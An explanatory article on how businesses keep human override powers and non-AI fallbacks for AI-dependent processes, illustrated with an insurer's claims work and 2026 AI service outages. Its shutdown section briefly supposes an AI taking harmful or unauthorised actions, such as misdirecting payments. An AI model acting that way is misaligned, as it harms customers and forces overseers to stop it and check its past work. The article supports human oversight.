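# Manual Overrides and Non-AI Fallbacks for Business Processes That Depend on AI

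## What are a manual override and a non-AI fallback?

Many businesses now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work that employees used to do, such as deciding insurance claims, answering customers, screening payments and writing code. These businesses can run into trouble when the AI gives wrong answers or no answers. A *manual override* is a person's power, together with the technical means, to reject or replace an AI system's output or to stop the system. A *non-AI fallback* is a prepared way to run the process without AI, using people, conventional software or both. If someone uses an override to stop the system, a fallback lets the work continue.

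To illustrate the difference, suppose an insurer's AI decides 2,400 claims a day, 240 of them urgent. Before buying the AI, the insurer employed 60 claims handlers, who each handled 40 claims a day. It now employs 12.

### Overriding a decision and stopping the system

Suppose the insurer's AI refuses a claim because it has mistaken the date on a repair bill for the date of the accident. A handler notices, cancels the refusal and pays the claim, while the AI continues to process the day's other claims. If the same mistake turned up in dozens of claims, the handler's manager might switch the whole system off. Both actions are manual overrides. Cancelling the refusal corrects one decision, but switching off the system leaves the insurer with a growing queue of undecided claims.

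European Union law also separates the two acts. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 14* in July 2026, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must provide such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. These people must also be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. That requirement concerns the state of the system, and the article has no rule on who decides the next case after the system halts.

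The same article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police, migration, border and asylum work. Where the rule applies, the process stops if those people are unavailable, even if the AI is working.

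An override requires both the power to overrule the AI and the means to do it. A claims handler has no override if her contract allows her to overrule the AI but her screen gives her no way to, or if she has a working button but standing orders never to press it. Sometimes the supplier controls the means. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, addresses this problem for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories. It advises operators to specify the conditions for switching AI features on or off, and to keep control of the switching themselves. The guidance applies to insurers only by analogy, but a claims department that rents its AI as part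 of a larger software package has much the same problem.

### Keeping the process going

In the same guidance, CISA advises operators to have non-AI fallbacks, or mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual," for any process that uses AI. It also advises them to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as a minimum quality for the AI's output, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. In one of the guidance's fictional examples, an AI predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. A plant that went back to inspecting its generator at fixed intervals would be using a non-AI fallback.

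CISA uses the word "failsafe" for these mechanisms, which can mislead because in much of engineering a fail-safe device stops in a harmless condition, as a lift does when its brakes grip after a cable breaks. An insurer whose software stopped issuing payments whenever the AI failed would be fail-safe in that sense, but its customers would not get their money while the software was stopped.

Besides people, a fallback can use *conventional software*, which follows written rules or fixed formulas and contains no learned model. An example is an insurer's program that approves every claim below a set sum if the policy was in force on the day. CISA adopts a broad definition of AI, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and a strict reader could count the insurer's program as AI. The introduction to the international standard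 from ISO/IEC (2023) draws a more usable distinction between machine learning and "human-coded logic". This distinction matters for a fallback because staff can read a written rule and work out beforehand what the program will do with a given claim, and the rule does not change when a supplier retrains a model.

Having a person approve the AI's work, often called keeping a human in the loop, is not a fallback either. If the AI stops producing recommendations, the handler has nothing to approve. She can carry on only if she has access to the files, the authority to decide and enough practice to decide a case from scratch. CISA therefore discusses human participation in decisions under oversight, and bypassing the AI under a separate heading. It does connect the two, since it lists keeping people trained as a benefit of oversight. That is plausible if the handler works through the case, but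 less so if she only clicks "approve".

### One without the other

The insurer could easily have an override without a fallback if its manager could stop the AI at any moment, but nobody had planned which claims the 12 handlers would take first or how they would reach the files. It could also have a fallback without an override if its software passed claims to a program of fixed rules whenever the AI failed to answer within a minute, but the handlers could neither change an AI decision nor switch the AI off.

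| What goes wrong | Override, no fallback | Fallback, no override |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wrongly refuses one claim | A handler corrects it | The refusal stands |
| The AI answers promptly but makes many mistakes | The manager stops it, and claims pile up | The AI carries on, because the fallback starts only when answers fail to arrive |
| The AI stops answering | Claims pile up | The fixed rules take over |

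In the middle row, the lack of a fallback also weakens the override, at least for the larger decision to stop the AI. A manager who knows that stopping it means a day of unanswered claims has a reason to leave a faulty system running. In the other arrangement, the fallback may work well but go unused because nobody can start it.

Official guidance for office uses of AI also treats the two separately. In 2024, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a profile of the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Its list of suggested actions includes the ability to deactivate a system under the retirement of AI systems, and fallbacks under failures in AI or data that an outside company supplies. An organisation could follow all the advice on deactivation without preparing another way to do the work.

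### Why a second AI supplier is not a non-AI fallback

A business may contract with a second AI company and send the work there when its usual supplier fails. This is often a good backup. If the insurer's usual supplier went offline for an afternoon, a second model might decide all the claims at nearly normal speed, which 12 people could not do.

The process still needs AI, however, and some problems affect every AI system the insurer could use. Both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. The fault may be in the insurer's own software that connects it to both suppliers. A badly designed claim form may cause both models to make the same mistake; NIST includes "algorithmic monoculture", the dependence of many users on the same or similar models, among the risks that organisations may need to rank. A court, a regulator or the insurer's own board might also forbid AI decisions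 on some kinds of claim, which would rule out the second model too.

Official wording differs on whether a fallback can be another AI model. NIST recommends policies for testing "rollover and fallback technologies" and adds that these may include manual processing. Because manual processing is optional, a business could follow the suggestion by switching from one model to another and still have no non-AI fallback. CISA's phrase, "non-AI systems", excludes that option. A model that runs on the insurer's own computers is still an AI fallback, as is a second supplier's model. It would keep working if the internet connection failed, but it could be just as wrong about the claims.

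A fallback that looks manual can also depend on AI. The insurer's handlers might plan to decide claims by hand but still rely on a learned model that reads scanned letters into the claims database. CISA advises operators to list their AI components and any other components that depend on them. The insurer can then test its fallback by switching off everything on the list and checking whether a handler can still open a claim, decide it and have it paid.

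### Two frameworks and the language of continuity

Discussions of how to organise manual overrides and fallbacks often refer to ISO/IEC 42001 and ITIL. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, contains requirements and guidance for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls the AI it provides or uses. ITIL is widely taught guidance on managing digital products and services, including what staff should do when a service fails.

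The two fit together because ISO/IEC deliberately left specific management processes out of the standard and allowed organisations to take them from other accepted frameworks. ITIL is being revised. In *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, Jouravlev and Griffith describe the new version as an evolution of ITIL 4, which dates from 2019. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the detailed practice guides at first stayed as they were in ITIL 4, with updates planned for the second half of 2026, so the wording of some ITIL terms may change.

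Most of the terms for planning a fallback come from business continuity, an older field concerned with keeping an organisation's products and services going through a disruption. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary collects definitions from ISO 22301, the field's international standard, and from related documents. A *business impact analysis* is a study of how much harm an interruption to each process does as time passes. An hour without decisions on claims may do the insurer almost no harm, but a fortnight may do a great deal. The business uses the analysis to work out the *maximum tolerable period of disruption*, the time after which the harm becomes unacceptable. It sets the *recovery time objective*, the target time for resuming the process, below that maximum to leave room for delay.

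A process can resume below its normal level of service. The *minimum business continuity objective* is the lowest acceptable level of service during a disruption, and ISO's definition of the recovery time objective refers to resuming at a minimum acceptable capacity. The insurer could therefore meet its target while the AI was still unavailable, if people or conventional software were deciding enough claims. It would then be in *degraded mode*, which means running a process at reduced volume, speed or quality while the normal way of running it is unavailable.

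ITIL uses some of these terms a little differently. AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020) defines a business impact analysis as the activity that "identifies vital business functions and their dependencies". This definition includes dependencies but not time, and the dependencies may take some effort to find in a business with AI spread through its software. ITIL v5 Compass' *Service Continuity Management*, an unofficial study guide, defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable time to restore a service after a disaster, and gives the example of restoring payment processing within four hours.

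This can cause a misunderstanding between departments. If the IT department counts the AI system as the service, it meets a four-hour target by getting the AI running again within four hours. But the claims department cares whether claims are moving, with or without the AI. Older editions of ITIL offer some help. IT Process Maps' *IT Service Continuity Management* gives the aim of the process as always being able to provide the minimum agreed levels of service, to support business continuity. On that view, the insurer would base the IT department's target on what the claims department needs.

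In ITIL, a *workaround* is a way to reduce or remove the effect of an incident before a full solution exists. IT Process Maps' *ITIL Glossary/ ITIL Terms W* describes workarounds as temporary solutions. A non-AI fallback used during an outage is a workaround prepared in advance, so a workaround that staff improvise during the outage is not a fallback.

Preparation usually includes a *runbook*, written step-by-step instructions for an operational task such as switching to a fallback. Someone also needs the authority to declare that the fallback should start, which continuity specialists call *invocation*. A *drill* is a planned exercise in which the handlers use the fallback to decide real or realistic claims without the AI. A meeting where managers talk through the plan is also a useful exercise, but it does not count as a drill.

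The last term, *silent degradation*, describes an AI system that keeps answering while the quality of its answers falls. This counts as a disruption under the ISO definition, which covers any unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery of products and services. But a recovery time objective can be applied only if someone knows when the disruption began. The insurer finds out within minutes if its AI supplier goes offline, because decisions stop arriving, but if the AI gets worse, the usual 2,400 decisions still arrive and the insurer learns of the problem only if someone checks a sample of them. The thresholds CISA recommends help here only if the insurer has decided beforehand how many wrong decisions in a sample are too many and who then switches to the fallback.

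## How do businesses lose the AI they depend on?

A business can lose its AI in four ways. In an *outage*, the supplier's service stops working. In a *withdrawal*, the supplier stops providing a model that still works, by choice or because a government orders it to. In *silent degradation*, the AI keeps answering, but its answers get worse. In a *deliberate shutdown*, the business switches the AI off itself, usually because the AI has done something harmful or unauthorised. A fallback that works for one of these may not work for another. For example, an insurer can let most claims wait through a two-hour outage, but not through a three-week withdrawal.

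### Three outages in one morning

On 3 September 2026, services from three large American AI companies failed within 80 minutes of one another, with no warning to customers. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time that several of its Claude models were returning errors. Grok, SpaceXAI's model, failed at about 6:30 (many reports still call the company xAI). OpenAI said in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) that a fault began to shut some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, at 7:43.

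| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem began (Pacific time) | 6:23 a.m. | 6:30 a.m. | 7:43 a.m. |
| Problem ended | 9:16 a.m. | about 10:05 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. |
| Company's explanation | "Infrastructure issue" | Outage at a data centre in Memphis | "Routing error" |

Sources can give different lengths for the same outage. By OpenAI's account, its fault lasted 34 minutes, until engineers put in a fix. But Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a monitoring firm's copy of OpenAI's status page, lists the incident as open for 1 hour 57 minutes. Xinhua mentions a later period of errors, which may explain some of the difference. Duke University's public IT log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), did not confirm that the OpenAI problem was over until 11:33 Pacific time, nearly four hours after it began. A business that waits for firm confirmation before it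 leaves its fallback should plan for the longest of these figures. It may also have to restore some connections afterward, since OpenAI warned that some Codex users might need to pair their phones with the service again.

Some AI remained available throughout the outages. Anthropic's list of affected models, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), includes its most powerful models but none of its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers whose work a smaller model could handle might have kept working without switching providers. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's cloud records and no acknowledgement from Google.

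Businesses that bought AI inside another company's product could also learn of the outage late. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, had an incident of 2 hours 14 minutes that morning and blamed it on Anthropic. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) records that Cursor posted its first notice at 7:17, almost an hour after Anthropic's. A software team that watched only Cursor's status page would have spent that time wondering whether the fault was its own.

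If the insurer had used Claude with ChatGPT as its backup, the backup would have worked for 80 minutes and then been unavailable for at least 34 minutes while Claude was still failing. CircleID argues that separate failures within the same few hours can do much the same damage as a shared one if an organisation's fallback is mainly to switch between a few outside AI suppliers.

### Did the failures share a cause?

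Only SpaceXAI said where the failure happened, which was at its Memphis data centre. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent computing power from it, but did not name them. ITPro notes that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. A reasonable guess is that one failure took down both Grok and much of Claude.

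The Memphis explanation remains a guess, because Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. The order of events does not settle it. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but puts Claude's errors seven minutes earlier, and such times may show when a company noticed a problem rather than when it began. Some Claude models kept working, which fits the Memphis explanation because Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A fault in one part of Anthropic's own systems would explain this equally well.

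There is less reason to connect OpenAI's failure with the other two. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra traffic. Overload can make an outage worse. When a faulty configuration change disrupted ChatGPT on 3 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) found that repeated attempts to connect had added load and slowed recovery in one region. However, that load came from retries during OpenAI's own outage, and it prolonged the outage rather than causing it.

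The outage of 20 April 2026 is a better test of the theory. OpenAI (2026) confirms that ChatGPT failed for some users between 7:18 and 9:00 a.m. Pacific time, mostly in South America, India and Europe, and that some people could not log in to Codex or its developer platform. Moorhouse (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage*, reported during the incident that Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had also gone down. That would have been a wider failure than September's, but the report relied on Downdetector, which collects user complaints. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reports that traffic to Claude and Gemini spiked slightly and that most other platforms stayed stable, so ChatGPT's users could switch to them. The better-supported account is that one supplier failed and the others absorbed the extra demand, which is weak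 evidence against the domino theory for September.

The companies usually suspected when several services fail at once were apparently working on 3 September. ITPro found no reported downtime at the three big cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

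However, outside companies do sometimes bring down an AI service. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services had errors over almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the trouble to an infrastructure provider, whose failed network maintenance disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks caused a second disruption. Any other AI company that relied on the same network in that region could have been affected too.

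IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a blog article from the engineers' association IEEE, divides an AI service into layers where a failure can start: the product the customer sees; the supplier's systems for logging users in, choosing a model and allocating capacity; the cloud company's computers and storage; and the network connections to all of these. Two AI suppliers might use separate systems in one layer but the same systems in another.

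Which layer fails also affects who notices. On 21 July, two days before the network failure, OpenAI had trouble with a database that handles logins (OpenAI, 2026). People could not sign in to ChatGPT, but those already signed in could continue, and the models kept answering requests from other companies' software. An insurer whose claims system connected directly to the model might have noticed nothing, while a claims handler who opened ChatGPT in a browser to check a policy could have been locked out.

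### How often outages happen

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, counts a day as "high-disruption" if a service receives more than ten times its own median daily number of complaints. IEEE ComSoc reports that the number of these days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026).

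That would make more than two in every five days high-disruption days for Claude, which probably reflects its growing popularity as much as its reliability. Claude received an average of 2,830 complaints a day in March, three times as many as in February, IEEE ComSoc reports. If Ookla calculated each median over its full 471-day study period, a much smaller failure would push a fast-growing service past the threshold at the end of the period than at the beginning. The rise from 6 to 51 is good evidence that more people are running into trouble, but it does not mean that AI services fail eight times as often.

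The suppliers' status pages have the opposite weakness, because they also count faults that hardly anyone notices. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) lists 190 incidents at OpenAI from April to September 2026, between 22 and 40 a month. In July, OpenAI had at least one incident open 60 per cent of the time. This figure covers faults of every severity in every product, so ChatGPT may well have worked normally for most people during many of those hours. Severity labels do not help much either, since Pulsetic lists the ChatGPT failure of 3 September as "minor".

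The length of incidents is more useful for planning than their number. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (Tomas, 2026) lists 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI that month, and most incidents across the AI suppliers surveyed ended within 30 to 60 minutes. But some last much longer. A networking fault in Anthropic's infrastructure on 26 and 27 March led to an incident of 9 hours 46 minutes on two of its main models, according to a copy of Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). A business should expect short outages every month and be ready for one that lasts a whole working day.

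### Withdrawal

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic argued that such a broad order forced it to disable the models for everyone, and it did so that night, giving customers a few hours' notice at most.

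They then waited at least 18 days. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, according to a copy of the announcement on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). Both models were back by 3 September, because Anthropic listed them among the models affected by that morning's outage.

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. For many businesses, switching to Opus 4.8 through the same supplier would have been more sensible than bringing in people. The switch would have been quick only for businesses that had already tried the older model on their own work. Those that had bought Fable 5 for tasks beyond Opus 4.8 would have had to do those tasks another way or leave them undone. Even so, the June withdrawal is a weak argument for a non-AI fallback and a better one for not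 tying a process to one model.

A slightly different order could have removed a second supplier's models as well. Officials told Anthropic they were concerned about a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards and reaching the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model on which it is built. Anthropic replied that it believed the same technique would draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic was disputing the order and had a strong incentive to say this, but if it was right, the government could have used the same grounds against those models. Having two American suppliers may therefore not protect a business, because both are subject to the same export rules.

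Suppliers can also withdraw access for commercial reasons, by retiring an old model or ending a customer's contract. The customer may have weeks or months to prepare, but the model may never come back. If it doesn't, the business needs a new permanent arrangement, and the fallback only has to keep the process running until that is in place.

### Silent degradation

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's systems lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the service stayed up.

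The earliest fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to take in much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system spread work among its servers, and the share grew, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Some customers were affected more than others because the system tended to keep sending a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

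Anthropic introduced two more faults in late August. One occasionally made Claude choose words that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. The other was in a shortcut for ranking possible next words by probability, which sometimes gave completely wrong results and dropped the most probable word from the list. The shortcut could work on one attempt and fail on the next, depending on details unrelated to the question.

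Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. The company published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

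A customer would have found the early stage just as hard to spot. Suppose the insurer had used Sonnet 4 for its 2,400 daily claims and checked a random sample of 50 decisions each day. At 0.8 per cent, about 19 claims a day would have gone to the wrong servers, and the sample would have had a one-in-three chance of including any of them. Even a misrouted claim in the sample might have been decided correctly. If the rate had stayed at 16 per cent for a whole day, the sample would have included about eight misrouted claims. A small sample can reveal a serious decline in quality, but a slight one may go unnoticed for weeks.

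Customers who used the same models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were mostly unaffected. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected far fewer on Google's, and the two later faults affected neither service. Customers who knew about the problem could have avoided most of it by switching to another route to the same model.

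### Deliberate shutdown

Suppose the insurer's AI starts paying claims into the wrong bank accounts, and a handler notices only after five days. The manager switches it off. The insurer must now decide new claims without the AI and also check 12,000 old decisions, which most outages would not require. Its 12 handlers can decide 480 claims a day between them. Suppose they spend half their time on the 240 urgent claims that arrive each day and the other half on the old decisions. If checking an old decision takes as long as making a new one, they will need 50 working days to finish checking. Ordinary new claims would wait all that time.

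A second AI supplier may not help much here. If the model was at fault, a different one might do better. But if the insurer had given the AI bad instructions, out-of-date account details or more power over payments than it needed, a new model would have the same problems. The manager cannot know which happened until someone investigates, and she would be unwise to turn on another AI before then.

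An organisation may also have to stop using an AI that is working properly. In February 2026, Kahn reports, President Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required the military to stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them for government contracts. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. The dispute was about how the Pentagon might use the models, not how they had performed, but these organisations faced much the same task as they would after a shutdown caused by an accident. They could not fall back on an older Claude model, as Anthropic's customers could in June, but they could still turn to a competitor. A contractor would first have had to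 find every place where it used Claude for government work, including any software with Claude built in.

### What each loss demands of a fallback

| | How the business finds out | How long the fallback may have to run | Would another AI supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Errors or missing answers, within minutes | Usually under an hour, occasionally a working day | Yes, unless it fails at the same time |
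| Withdrawal | An announcement, perhaps the same evening | Weeks, or until a permanent replacement is ready | Yes, unless the same order covers it |
| Silent degradation | Checks on the AI's answers, perhaps after weeks | Until the supplier finds and corrects the fault | Yes, if the supplier caused the fault |
| Deliberate shutdown | Someone notices the harm | Until the business has found the cause and checked past decisions | Only if the model caused the harm |

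The durations differ enough to require different plans. In an eight-hour day, about 300 claims reach the insurer each hour, 30 of them urgent, and its handlers can decide 60. In an outage as long as Claude's on 3 September, they could decide every urgent claim and leave about 700 others for the AI when it came back. The insurer would mainly need to switch to its handlers quickly, and conventional software can help by detecting the failure and automatically passing them the urgent claims.

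If a model were withdrawn as in June and the insurer had no other model to use, the number of undecided claims would grow by 1,920 each working day and pass 23,000 by the end of the month. Starting the fallback quickly would make little difference. The insurer would need a way to bring in more handlers or settle simple claims by fixed rules, and would need to know how long each kind of claim can wait.

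The non-AI fallback matters most when a second AI supplier has also failed, when the law forbids using that supplier, or when nobody yet knows whether its AI would repeat the harm. The insurer might need its handlers for half an hour if the second supplier has failed, and for months in the other two cases.

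## When should a process be able to run without AI?

Most businesses that depend on AI use it for many jobs, only some of which need a non-AI fallback. An insurer's marketing department that loses its AI for a day can write its own advertisements or wait, but the same outage in the claims department may leave a family whose house has flooded with nowhere to spend the night.

After the outages of 3 September 2026, Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, advised IT managers to sort their AI work by its effect on the business. Some work can wait in a queue, some can go to a smaller model and some has to go back to people. The note, written for the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, leaves each business to work out which work belongs where. A business can do that by asking five questions about each process:

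1. How fast does the harm grow while the process is at a standstill?
2. Can the business undo the harm afterwards?
3. How long might the AI be gone?
4. Is there another way to do the work well enough?
5. What would it cost to keep that other way ready?

### Working through the questions

A business impact analysis should show how fast the harm from a failure grows, which is seldom steady. Suppose a company uses AI to check timesheets before it pays its staff on the last day of the month. A failure on the 5th harms nobody for three weeks, but a failure on the 30th may leave everyone unpaid the next day. The company should base its maximum tolerable period of disruption on the worst day for a failure, unless it keeps different plans for different dates.

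A business has a reason to keep a non-AI fallback when delay would do lasting harm. An insurer that pays late for a dented car can add interest, but it has no such remedy for a patient who missed an operation because nobody approved it in time. A fallback may also make more mistakes than the AI did, and if those mistakes would do lasting harm, the business may do better to stop the process until the AI returns.

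Many schemes for rating the risks of AI concentrate on mistakes. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes sorting AI uses by their possible effects on well-being, safety and legal compliance, assessing the risk, and matching the amount of human oversight to it. This is a sensible way to decide where people should check the AI's answers, but it can miss the harm caused when the AI stops working. An AI that books hospital appointments may seldom hurt anyone by its choices, yet patients could go without treatment if the hospital could not book appointments for a week. A business that has already rated its AI systems for oversight should therefore also rate them by how much harm an interruption would cause.

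The business can then compare the maximum tolerable period with how long the AI is likely to be unavailable, which ranges from under an hour for most outages to weeks for a withdrawal. A process that can wait longer than any likely loss of the AI needs no fallback.

Part of the time a process can go without decisions passes before the fallback starts. If the limit is four hours, and staff take an hour to notice the failure, half an hour to get permission to switch and an hour to reach the files, only an hour and a half remains. A fallback that takes two hours to produce its first decision would be too late.

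A fallback is useful only if it is fast and accurate enough with the people, files and software the business would still have without the AI. Some processes never had a manual version. For example, a shop that uses AI to answer customers in 30 languages may never have employed speakers of most of those languages. If an interruption would do unacceptable harm and no fallback exists, the business has a good reason to hand less of the process to AI.

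Cost comes last because a business needs to price only the alternatives that would work.

### Four possible answers

| Answer | What happens to the work | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The business accepts new work and holds it until the AI returns | Delay does little harm, and the AI should be back before that changes |
| Stop safely | The business turns new work away and leaves unfinished work in a known state | A poor decision would do more harm than no decision |
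| Run a reduced service | People or conventional software do the urgent part | Some of the work cannot wait, and the alternative cannot handle all of it |
| Run in full without AI | People or conventional software do everything | None of the work can wait, and a full alternative is affordable |

Waiting for the AI to return takes some preparation. The business has to save incoming work somewhere that does not depend on the AI, tell customers how long they may have to wait, and set a time limit after which it will do something else. Without a limit, staff may keep waiting because they expect the AI back soon, until the harm is serious.

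Stopping safely is easy if the AI only makes recommendations, but harder with an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions. Tauschek warns that a failed request to an agent may involve minutes of work and partly completed changes. For example, an insurer's agent might approve a claim and send the money, then fail before recording the payment. A handler who took over would see the claim listed as unpaid and might pay it again.

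To prevent this, Tauschek recommends checkpoints, which are saved records of how far a task has got, and operations that are safe to repeat. For example, a payment system might give each claim a unique payment number and reject a second payment with the same number. These precautions are useful under all four answers, because whoever resumes the work, including the AI, needs a record of where it stopped.

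It is rarely practical for people to take over all of an AI's work, since the business may need nearly as many of them as it employed before it bought the AI. Conventional software can sometimes keep the whole process running. A delivery company might use AI to plan its vans' routes each morning and keep its old fixed routes on file. If the AI failed, the drivers could follow the old routes and still deliver every parcel. The company would spend more on fuel, but its customers might not notice.

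### The insurer's claims

The insurer needs separate answers for urgent and non-urgent claims, because only 240 of its 2,400 daily claims are urgent. Its minimum business continuity objective should be to decide all 240 on the day they arrive. At 40 claims each a day, six of its 12 handlers could do that, which leaves room for holidays and sickness.

The other 2,160 claims can wait, but the insurer needs to say for how long. Suppose its analysis shows that customers can manage without a decision for ten working days. The six remaining handlers could decide 240 of these claims a day, taking the oldest first. They would finish the first day's ordinary claims on the ninth day, but at the end of the twelfth day about 1,440 of the second day's claims would reach the ten-day limit still undecided.

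During an ordinary outage, the insurer could therefore run a reduced service for urgent claims and let the others wait. This plan would have been harder to sustain during the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which lasted about 12 working days. An insurer that depended on one of those models and had no replacement would have reached its limit just as the model came back. Because it could not have known when the model would return, it would have needed to start arranging more handlers, or fixed rules for simple claims, well before the tenth day.

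The plan is weaker if the AI also separates urgent claims from ordinary ones, because the handlers would begin the outage with a single unsorted queue. If sorting takes a minute per claim, 2,400 claims would take 40 hours, a full day's work for five handlers. The other seven could decide 280 claims, only just enough to cover the urgent ones. A question on the claim form, such as whether the customer has somewhere safe to sleep, would let conventional software do much of the sorting.

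The insurer should also repeat the exercise when its business changes. If claims doubled and the insurer hired nobody, 480 urgent claims would arrive each day, and the handlers could meet the objective only if none of them was ever away.

### When stopping is better than a fallback

Suppose a bank uses AI to check the passports and video selfies of people who open accounts online. It receives 1,000 applications a day, ten of them from criminals, and the AI catches nine of the ten. If the AI fails, branch staff can look at the same pictures, but they have had little practice with forged documents and catch only four.

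With the staff in charge, six criminals would open accounts each day. If each account costs the bank $5,000, the fallback would cost $30,000 a day in fraud. Closing online applications instead might drive away 20 honest customers a day, worth $200 each, which would cost the bank $4,000 a day. Closing applications is therefore cheaper for the bank, and it is better for the criminals' future victims, who may never get their money back.

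These invented figures describe a short outage. If the AI were withdrawn for several weeks, the bank might lose far more customers for each day it stayed closed, and it would have time to train staff or ask applicants to bring their passports to a branch. The best response may therefore change within the first three weeks.

The insurer could face a similar choice if its AI had been sending payments to the wrong bank accounts. The handlers could safely keep deciding claims, but if the stored account details were wrong, sending the payments by hand would repeat the error. The insurer should hold the payments until someone has checked the details.

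### When people can no longer do the work

Some processes have become too fast for people to do. If a company uses AI to screen 200 card payments a second for fraud, and an investigator needs 30 seconds to check each one, the company would need 6,000 investigators working at once to replace the AI. Every shopper would still have to wait half a minute at the till.

Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that, in uses such as financial fraud detection, people monitor the AI and step in occasionally, so that they do not slow it down. They also point out that human review can delay urgent decisions. Their arrangement is reasonable while the AI is running, but when it fails, the people monitoring it cannot make 200 decisions a second themselves.

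The company could still run a reduced service on conventional software, which might approve small payments on cards with a normal history and decline the rest. This would usually be better than approving every payment and accepting the fraud, or declining every payment and leaving customers unable to pay. People could set the limits and handle complaints, but the company should not call this a return to manual work, because no person would be checking the payments.

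### The cost of keeping a fallback

The main argument against giving every process a fallback is that most fallbacks would be expensive and go unused. To run in full without AI, the insurer would need the 48 handlers it no longer employs. They would have little to do on most days, and at $50,000 each they would cost $2.4 million a year, which would cancel much of the saving from buying the AI.

A useful way to judge such an expense is to work out how often the fallback would have to be used to pay for itself:

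Break-even number of losses a year = yearly cost of the fallback ÷ harm it prevents in each loss

If a 12-day withdrawal would cost the insurer $1 million in compensation and lost customers, and the extra handlers would prevent all of that loss, they would pay for themselves only if there were 2.4 such withdrawals a year. The reduced service is far cheaper because it relies on existing staff. If training, drills and separate access to the files cost $24,000 a year, and each undecided urgent claim causes $200 of harm a day, a lost day costs $48,000. The reduced service then pays for itself if it prevents one lost day every two years.

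To use this calculation, a manager only has to judge whether a loss is likely to happen more or less often than the break-even rate, not predict exactly how often AI suppliers will fail. However, the calculation requires a price for the harm, which may be hard to justify when the harm is a missed operation. It also treats a loss that would bankrupt the business like any other. To guard against such a loss, a business might reasonably keep a fallback that costs more than it saves on average, just as people buy fire insurance.

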